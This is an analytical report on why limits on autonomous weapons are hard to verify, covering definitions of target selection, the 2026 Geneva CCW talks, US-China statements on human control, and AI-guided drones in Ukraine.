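# Verifying Limits on AI Weapons: Why Reconnaissance, Targeting and Lethal Autonomy Are Hard to Tell Apart

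## What a limit on AI weapons would restrict, and what it means to verify one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search camera footage, recognise vehicles, plan routes and steer munitions. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have argued over how far this should go, and much of the argument is about who, or what, decides to attack somebody. One proposal would let machines look for targets and follow them but require a person to decide on each attack.

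Two rival states could turn that split into a reciprocal limit, which each side keeps only if the other does. Each then needs a way to tell whether the other complies. That is hard because the same camera, recognition software and aircraft can be used in both permitted and prohibited systems. A drone that needs a person's order to fire may look identical from the ground to one that doesn't, and the same drone may even need an order one day and not the next.

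### One patrol, from search to strike

Suppose an army sends a drone along forty kilometres of road behind the enemy's front. It carries a camera, a thermal sensor, a computer and one small missile. Its flight follows the targeting cycle: the steps from finding a possible target to identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack, attacking and assessing the result. (American doctrine cuts up the same work as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.)

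A drone's thermal sensor detects a warm shape on a cold road. Software trained on thousands of labelled pictures identifies the shape as a military fuel truck, with a confidence score of, say, 0.87. The software then tracks the truck by keeping the camera on it and predicting where it will come out when it drives under trees. Up to this point the drone has done reconnaissance, all of which an unarmed aircraft could have done, and has produced information about the truck's type, location and direction of travel.

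The next step is target selection, the decision to attack a particular object, person or group. Unlike tracking, it requires judging whether the truck is really military, whether a bus is close behind it, and whether attacking it justifies using the only missile on board. Targeting, in the narrow sense, begins here, when information about the truck is first used for an attack on it. There is no outward sign of this, because the drone keeps flying the same circle with its camera pointing the same way.

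The use of force begins when the drone launches the missile. A seeker in the missile's nose steers it into the truck. This is terminal guidance, meaning on-board control of the last stretch of flight towards a target already chosen. The drone then films the wreck so that an analyst or more software can judge the damage. This is reconnaissance again, and it may restart the cycle.

An observer with a good radar might detect the missile, but radar can't show whether a person or a computer chose the truck as its target.

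### Where the person sits

The four basic categories of weapon differ in who makes that choice.

- A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person aims and fires over a communication link.
- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.
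- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator watches and can stop an attack.

Public debate mostly uses the shorthand of a "loop", the circuit from sensing to deciding to acting. With a remotely operated or semi-autonomous weapon, the person is in the loop because no attack happens until she picks the target. With an operator-supervised weapon, she is on the loop because the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, she is out of the loop once she switches it on.

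The difference shows when the radio link fails. If the drone over the road needs a person to select the truck, jamming the link before she does prevents the attack. If she can only veto the attack, jamming the link stops her from doing so, and the drone attacks the truck unless its designers made it abort whenever it loses contact.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. It leaves a person in the loop, at least formally, but the label doesn't indicate how long that person looked at the image.

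The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), similarly described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. States still dispute what counts as selecting.

### Owning a weapon, being able to do something with it, and doing it

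A promise about weapons can restrict which weapons a state possesses, what those weapons can do, or how the state uses them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to possess chemical weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capability by capping each battleship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Many states joined it while reserving the right to answer gas with gas, so the ban bound them only as long as their enemies also observed it.

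A possession limit would bar the army from owning autonomous weapons, so somebody would first have to decide whether the drone over the road is one. A capability limit would let the army keep armed drones as long as they carried no software that could go from recognising a truck to attacking it. A use limit would let the army keep both the drone and the software if it promised that a person would select every target.

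These promises require different evidence. Verifying a possession limit means finding and counting objects. Verifying a capability limit means examining what is inside the machine, much of it code. A use limit concerns what a weapon does at one moment in one flight, which may leave no trace that an outsider can reach. A use limit is also easier to break, because the state already has the weapon and needs only to change a setting, while under a possession limit it would have to build one. When a state converts permitted weapons into forbidden ones before the other side can respond, arms controllers call it breakout.

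The split between machine reconnaissance and human decision is, in its usual form, a use limit.

### Monitoring, verifying, reassuring

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. Monitoring is only the gathering, as when a satellite photographs a drone base every morning. This becomes part of verification when an analyst counts forty drones in the pictures, compares that number with a treaty ceiling of thirty, and works out whether the extra ten are decoys, unarmed trainers or a breach.

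States monitor rivals even without an agreement, but verification requires a commitment whose terms are definite enough to check evidence against. A limit of thirty drones is definite enough, while a requirement for "human control" may or may not be, depending on how the parties defined it.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, for example, did not remove any missiles. People sometimes mistake such measures for verification because they produce information, but the other government chooses what to send. If a state announces a drone exercise in advance, its neighbour is less likely to panic but still doesn't know whether a person or software will select the targets.

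### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have made three sets of statements that bear on the subject. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement concerns only the use of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't cover a conventional strike on a target such as a truck on the road. An order to launch nuclear weapons is rare and comes from the top of a government, whereas a drone unit may select dozens of targets in a day.

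The next statements came from Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Lonergan (2026) quotes both accounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* According to the Chinese account, the countries can continue their dialogue on AI, and "AI must be kept under human control". According to the American account, they agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026. In that account, they also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Shortly before the visit, at a meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, American officials had proposed the dialogue as a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect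 national security.

Lonergan classes all this as confidence-building. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI, and neither includes a means of enforcement or verification. That seems right, but it isn't much of a criticism, since nobody presented them as arms control.

The third set is harder to classify. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Bessent described the outcome on CNBC on 20 November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI make ..." ("make makes" appears in the published quotation) and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he restated the shared position as "no major military operation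 should be launched without a human being involved". He added that competition between the two countries over AI would not affect the agreement.

The statement contains two promises, one much broader than the other. "Any military decisions" would cover the choice of the truck. "Major military actions" probably would not, since one missile fired at one truck is not major, although ten thousand drones with a missile each might be. Bessent did not say what counts as major. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers both a person who selects each target and a commander who orders the operation without seeing any of the targets.

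No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. In China's account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is close to the September wording and not specific to weapons. The rule about military decisions, the word "major" and the bar on autonomy therefore all come from one official's description. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Checking such a commitment would first require a text, and might not be possible even then.

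### The Geneva conference of November 2026

While Bessent was on television, diplomats in Geneva were in the last hours of a conference on the same subject. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework with five protocols, each on one category of weapon. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anybody had used such a weapon in war. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to block a decision.

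The conference had before it the work of an expert group whose previous mandate, repeated in a CCW (2025) meeting document, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted those elements on 4 September 2026. A weapon does not count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the elements when the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. For weapons that do count, the elements list measures such as a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on target types, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

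The group agreed on these words but not on what they require. In a United Nations transcript from September, Turkey's delegate states for the record that the references to control "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observed that the group had confirmed general principles of the law of war without agreeing on the content of any prohibition.

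States arrived in November with incompatible plans for what should come next. The United States wanted a non-binding text, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a compromise. His proposal can be compared with the adopted text, which is described most fully in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

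| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal nature open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., it would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

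The final text therefore gives the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument, by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how the existing law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. The group's 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

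News reports of the outcome differed in tone. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that states had opened a path to an agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) focused more on how opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the decision. The legal news service Jurist quotes the Swiss hosts calling it a "significant step forward" and the ICRC regretting the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The decision is a small but real advance on the previous mandate, because the group moves from listing elements to writing the instrument. But no state has accepted a new restriction on any weapon, and the states that removed "negotiate" in November can also block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

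On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and 日本時事新聞 lists China among the abstainers. The countries with the most to limit are mostly outside the majority that wants binding rules, and a protocol without them would not restrict their weapons. The expert group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

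## What counts as selecting a target

The Geneva elements, like most definitions of an autonomous weapon, depend on the words "select" and "engage". Diplomats mostly agree that engaging a target means carrying out the attack on it, but they have had far more trouble with "select". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traced the word's use in the expert group's debates since 2014 and found no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves.

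Military usage doesn't settle what counts as selecting a target, because armed forces select targets in several steps. Under NATO doctrine, staff officers list candidate targets, check the intelligence behind them, remove the unlawful ones, rank the rest and send an approved list to the units. The crew must then confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. In principle, a computer could do any of these steps. A definition of an autonomous weapon has to specify which steps a person must do, and governments disagree about this.

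### The American definition

In 2012 the United States became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

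These definitions overlap because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its owner intends. If a drone's software can pick targets, but the army intends to use it only against targets that soldiers have picked, the drone fits both definitions. Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril markets them as having an operator "on the loop", and an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. If so, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon because of how Anduril and its customers have set it up, and they could set it up differently.

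The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It allows the software of a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets", point them out to an operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance. The software may therefore identify a truck as a potential target but may not identify the same truck "for engagement". The image analysis can be the same in both cases, and the difference is whether a missile launch follows without anyone ordering it.

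An operator can select a specific, discrete group of targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", without picking each object individually. Choosing a type of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as selecting a specific group.

Homing missiles that lock on only after launch complicate this further, because the crew fires before the seeker has found anything. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker can find only the intended target. The same missile fits the category less well if the crew fires it into a valley full of vehicles.

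The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone may find and rank targets with no person involved, as long as something else does the shooting. If the drone sends coordinates straight to a gun battery whose computer fires on them, the two together do what an autonomous weapon does. Whether the directive covers the drone then depends on whether officials regard the two as one weapon system. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose removing that doubt by including in the definition any software that selects targets and directs weapons against them.

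Some weapons that are clearly autonomous under the directive are exempt from senior review. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service on warships since 1980, which searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without an operator's input. The exemption applies if an operator supervises the weapon, it attacks objects and not people, and it defends a crewed ship or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a human response. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A treaty that banned every weapon covered by the American definition would ban the Phalanx. The United States would surely want an exception for defensive weapons, and inspectors would then have to judge which guns qualify.

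Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive neither bans them nor requires a person in the loop. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who thought the policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision. The 2012 text contained no such rule, and the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Analysts in Beijing are unlikely to find the policy easier to interpret than the colonel did.

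### The revision due in September 2026

This wording may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 wording, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

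The memorandum contains no new definition. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which does not change the meaning of "select". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline and, in a letter, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is already organising the forces that would use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received a timetable for setting up the new command.

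A yearly review makes sense for a national policy because the technology changes quickly, but it would be awkward in a reciprocal limit. If an agreement referred to the American definition, the Pentagon could change what both sides had promised by editing its own directive. The parties would have to write their own definition and keep it fixed.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It dates from the early 1990s and needs only conventional software. It targets enemy radars and carries a library of the signals they emit. Its crew sets the area to search, and in autonomous mode, Allen writes, it can circle there for up to nine hours. When it receives a signal that matches an entry in the library, it homes in on the source and attacks without anyone confirming the match.

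The crew chooses a type of target, an area and a time period, but the Harpy's software picks the individual radar. A type of target is not a specific target group, so the Harpy is autonomous under the directive. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly calls it autonomous. Sari agrees that the Harpy selects targets, because it searches for individual members of a category and commits to attacking whichever one it finds.

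Suppose instead that a satellite has found one air-defence radar on a hill, with no other radar within fifty kilometres, and the crew sends a Harpy to search a small area over that hill. The crew can say that it selected this radar. The directive's clause on homing missiles arguably supports the claim, since the crew has made it likely that the weapon will find only the intended target. Only the crew's knowledge has changed, and the aircraft and its library are the same as before.

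Then a truck carrying a second radar drives into the area, and its crew switches the radar on. If the Harpy strikes the truck, it has attacked something that nobody selected, even though its code and orders are the same.

### The tank formation that scatters

Tan poses a case that the directive doesn't clearly resolve. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. The drones arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered to find cover.

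At launch, a person has selected the target. The brigade's commander chose a particular formation at a particular place, which is almost word for word the directive's example of a specific target group. This remains true while the drones are in the air. If they had found the formation intact, their software could have divided the tanks among them, because software is permitted to rank targets within a group that a person has selected.

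But the drones arrive over an empty field and begin to search the woods around it. A tank doing 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if the formation broke up soon after the reconnaissance, each tank could now be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. One of the drones finds a tank under some trees. If a reconnaissance aircraft has followed this tank continuously since the commander's decision, it is still one of those he selected. If not, the drone's software can identify it only as a tank of the right model, and the software has selected it as a member of that type.

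It may well belong to the original formation, but it may also belong to another unit or to a crew trying to surrender. Tan thinks that letting the swarm keep searching would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

One clause in the directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or ask for more input. Under this clause, the answer again depends on what somebody intended. If the commander intended the drones to destroy those tanks wherever they went, searching the woods is consistent with his intentions.

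### An operator who can only say "go"

In both of these cases a person made a decision too early, but a person can also become involved very late. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who in 2013 proposed compliance measures for a ban on autonomous weapons, raised the case of an operator who can only say "go" to a single proposed target. Her screen might show a button and one truck with a box around it. She could approve or decline the attack, but she couldn't ask for other candidates or choose the vehicle behind the truck.

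To select normally means to choose among alternatives. The software has already picked out this truck from everything else on the road, and the operator can only attack it or not attack. Under the directive, she has still selected the truck, because software may point out potential targets as long as the operator makes the decision.

An operator who rejects half of the proposed targets has a large influence on what the army attacks. One proposal with time to study it may be better than ten with no time. How well she can judge what she sees probably matters more than the number of options.

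At Geneva the same case produced a dispute about loopholes. If selecting a target means giving final approval, a weapon falls outside the definition even if its operator approves everything. Sari would read "select" broadly, to include finding and identifying the target, and then ask which of these tasks people did and which the machine did. Those are the right facts to ask about, but with the "go" button, where the software has done most of the selecting, a treaty would still have to specify whether the operator's share is enough to keep the weapon outside the definition.

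### Competing definitions

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Geneva group has kept changing its own. In 2019 its members agreed to speak of autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target". By May 2025 the draft said only "select and engage". Since December 2025 it has again listed three actions, now joined by "and" instead of "or".

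The choice between "and" and "or" affects which weapons the definition covers. Joining the three tasks with "or" could make a homing missile that only steers itself into a target count as an autonomous weapon, while "and" lets a state exclude a weapon by giving a person just one of the tasks. Some delegations preferred "and" because they feared restrictions on weapons they already use lawfully. Others wanted "and/or" in the later drafts to prevent evasion.

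The December 2025 draft also clarified that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have only described the kind of target it should look for. An exception followed in March 2026. Under its June wording, a weapon doesn't count as autonomous if the people behind the attack have determined the "specific target or group of targets". The September elements apply the exception only if a person also decides the timing. On a strict reading, this is tougher than the American directive, which allows a semi-autonomous weapon to control when it fires.

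The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2015 it said that selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, which covers a great deal of software. Britain, by contrast, suggested in 2018 that systems like the Phalanx gun can detect a target using parameters that a person has set, but can't both detect and select one by their own reasoning. The Phalanx fits the American definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, so even close allies have disagreed about a system that has been in service for decades.

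China's definition is much narrower. In a working paper for the Geneva group in July 2022, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and gave them five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings, and their abilities grow beyond what people expect.

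The definition most naturally means that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by accepting a ban. The paper also described "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. A Harpy that its crew can't call back seems to fall between the two categories. It isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

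| Definition | What brings a weapon under it | Harpy sent against any enemy radar | Harpy sent against one known radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Defense | It can select and engage without further intervention | Autonomous | Arguably semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | It selects and engages without human intervention | Autonomous | Open to dispute |
| Geneva elements | It identifies, selects and engages, and no person decides on the specific target and timing | Autonomous | Depends on what counts as deciding the timing |
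| China, 2022 | It has all five characteristics | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" |

Suppose two rivals that both own Harpies make a one-sentence promise not to use autonomous weapons. This is plausible, since Israel sold some Harpies to China in the 1990s. The first state uses the American definition, launches its Harpies only at radars its satellites have already located, and reports that its crews selected every target. Its rival uses the Chinese definition, sends Harpies over a whole province to attack any enemy radar they find, and reports that it has no unacceptable weapons.

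Each state is telling the truth by its own definition. If the first accuses the second of a breach, the second can answer that they both own the same drone with the same software.

### Precision or flexibility

Tan argues for sharper definitions because defence companies describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, soldiers need to know what their weapons will do, and governments can't write common rules if they mean different things by the same words. He wants the Pentagon to keep the directive but clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, which would help with the case of the scattered tanks.

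The United States has defended some deliberate vagueness. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, it said that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, because the crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react and may have no civilians nearby, while a drone over a town may have an hour to act and hundreds of people beneath it. One rule for both would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. Precise rules also become harder to apply as technology changes. Allen warned that if every retraining of a machine-learning model required a new senior review, the process could become impossible to get through. Engineers working under a precise rule also know exactly how far they can go without breaking it.

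A flexible rule works fairly well inside one government because someone has the authority to settle doubtful cases. Rivals share no such authority, and each will settle doubtful cases in its own favour, so a reciprocal limit needs a cruder and sharper rule than a national policy does. A treaty could, for example, require a person to designate each target no more than five minutes before impact, with the designation lapsing if the weapon loses track of the target. Under that rule, the order to strike the tank formation would have expired before the drones arrived, as would an order to a Harpy that spent an hour circling the hill.

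Armies would resent a rule like this because it would forbid some attacks that a careful commander could justify, and would often require a radio link that the enemy can jam. But two hostile militaries could apply it to the same flight and reach the same answer, which they can't do with the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### What an agreed definition leaves open

A limit on weapons that select their own targets cannot be verified without a definition of "select" that an analyst can check against the facts. If the state with the satellites handed over the complete file on one Harpy flight, including the software, the flight data and the crew's orders, the two sides could still disagree about whether the Harpy selected its target, because they already agree on what happened and dispute only what to call it. Under the five-minute rule, an analyst could settle the question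 by comparing two times.

But the state has strong reasons not to hand over the file, because it would show an enemy how to hide from the weapon. Without the file, an observer on the ground sees only a small drone circle and dive, and may not be able to tell whether the Harpy was sent against one known radar or against any radar.

The wording of a rule also determines which facts inspectors have to establish. A rule about what a weapon can do would require them to examine its software, which the owner can replace after they leave. A rule about what the owner intends would require orders, training manuals and some insight into officers' thinking. Two governments could therefore agree on the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes the phrase "is intended to", and still have no way to check that part of it. A five-minute rule requires a trustworthy record of when a person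 designated the target and when the weapon hit it.

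## How a reconnaissance drone becomes an autonomous weapon

A sharp definition helps only if an observer can tell which side of it a machine is on, and there is a simple engineering argument that this is often impossible. It has three premises:

1. Reconnaissance drones, weapons that people direct and autonomous weapons share most of their functions.
2. What separates them can be a software setting.
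3. Their owner can change software quickly, without an outsider seeing it.

If all of this is true, photographs of a drone from every side can't show an observer whether it will attack on its own, now or later. The evidence for shared functions is strong. Only some weapons have the setting for autonomous attack, and how quickly an army can add it depends mostly on work done long before.

### The functions they share

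An attack needs six functions, whether people or software perform them. The first three are detecting, classifying and tracking, which the drone over the road carried out on the fuel truck. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) groups these three as automatic target recognition. The fourth is locating the object, which combines the drone's position with the direction of its camera to convert a point in the image into a point on a map. The fifth is steering, which moves the aircraft in relation to the object. The sixth is the release of force, which is the launch of a missile, the drop of a bomb or, with a loitering munition, the impact itself.

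The first four functions have many peaceful uses. Skydio, an American drone company, developed its first tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, and early users followed athletes with it. Its engineers later adapted the software for soldiers. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mostly to find and follow vehicles, other drones and jamming equipment. Ukrainian units use information from these drones to direct strike drones and artillery.

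A drone that follows a car at a distance and one that flies into it share some of the same steering, because both need a constantly updated estimate of where the car is. Hitting the car is harder because there is less time to correct an error. The release of force is the only function an unarmed drone lacks completely.

The table shows each type of machine in its simplest form. Target selection has its own row, although it is a decision about the target rather than a seventh function of the machine.

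| Function | Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Remotely operated weapon | Weapon with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Person or software | Person | Person, sometimes software | Software |
| Classifying | Person or software | Person | Person, sometimes software | Software |
| Tracking | Person or software | Person | Software after lock-on | Software |
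| Locating | Software | Person or software | Person or software | Software |
| Target selection | Nobody | Person | Person | Software |
| Steering | Person or software | Person | Person, then software | Software |
| Releasing force | Absent | Person | Person commits, software completes | Software |

A modern unarmed drone may have more in common with an autonomous weapon than a basic armed drone does, because it may find, classify and follow vehicles by itself. The basic armed drone may contain no recognition software at all, since its pilot watches the video and steers. Ranking drones by the sophistication of their software would therefore put some unarmed ones near the top.

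The hardware overlaps as well. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone, carries a small Nvidia computer called a Jetson Orin, and its maker, Quantum Systems, is developing target recognition software for it. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of Russian attack drones in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. Finding one in a drone therefore suggests that the drone can process images on board, but is little evidence of what the processing is for.

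A reconnaissance drone and an attack drone can even share the same airframe. Ukraine's most common drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. According to CSIS, units turn one basic FPV model into a scout, a bomber, a one-way attack drone or a radio relay by changing what it carries.

### Why jamming moves functions on board

A pilot who flies an attack drone by radio must receive video and send commands. Jamming from beside the target gets stronger as the drone approaches, and the radio signal also weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

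Terminal guidance lets a drone reach its target even if it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way. In Ukraine that is usually the last several hundred metres, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026). The range at which such software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

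CSIS put the share of successful strikes at 10 to 20 percent for drones without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent for drones with it. At the lower rates, an army needs an average of five to ten drones per hit, and at the higher rates, fewer than two. This roughly fits what users told CSIS, that one or two drones now do a job that used to take eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who had no controlled trial to draw on, and "success" could mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Claims about moving targets conflict. The Ukrainian company ZIR says its kit can hit vehicles travelling at up to 64 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*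 gives the highest figure, up to 95 percent, for AI-assisted interceptors, which hunt other drones against the sky, where there is less to mistake for a target.

Terminal guidance helps only if the link lasts until the pilot has selected a target. If the software can lock on only within one kilometre of the target and the jammer cuts the link at three, the pilot loses contact with the drone before she can select one.

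A drone can avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre, which lets its pilot keep control until the end. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models now account for 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The shares across all forces are lower. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia in April. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to give up human selection of targets, though people who call autonomy inevitable tend to forget this. A fibre may stretch for many kilometres, but it isn't practical for reaching a city several hundred kilometres away.

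The other option is to let the software search for targets. ZIR is working towards a drone that can fly to a specified zone, find targets there and attack them without any communication. Russia seems to have tried something similar in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a drone killed three civilians. Kramer reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials, it was then to select its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks its makers had trained it to recognise. It had no antenna, so nobody could have corrected it.

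Ukrainian officials regard this as full autonomy. A Russian lawyer could reply that people had selected the petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it. This is the same argument as the one over the Harpy.

### Operation Spiderweb, and how common these drones are

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets by hand on their screens. Each drone could also adjust its course after losing the pilot's signal, identify and rank targets through its camera, and detonate on impact without a command.

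By that account, the drones had nearly every function in the last column of the table, and the operators' choices on the screen kept them semi-autonomous. They might have managed without those choices on an airfield, where a parked bomber is large, still and unlike anything around it, but they would probably have done much worse in a town. How close a drone is to being a usable autonomous weapon depends a good deal on where its owner wants to send it.

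Such drones were a small minority in the years for which totals exist. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. In 2025 a $50 million Pentagon contract provided for 33,000 AI strike kits from Auterion, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*, a summary of reporting by the Financial Times. That is about $1,500 a kit. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reported that Ukraine's armed forces expected 3 million FPV drones that year, so the kits would have equipped about one in ninety. Other companies also sell kits, so the real share was surely higher.

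Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for 2026, and the available reports are less precise. Hunder (2026) wrote in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* that drones were "still mostly flown by pilots" in June, although the two armies were launching thousands a day. In September the Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within the next few years.

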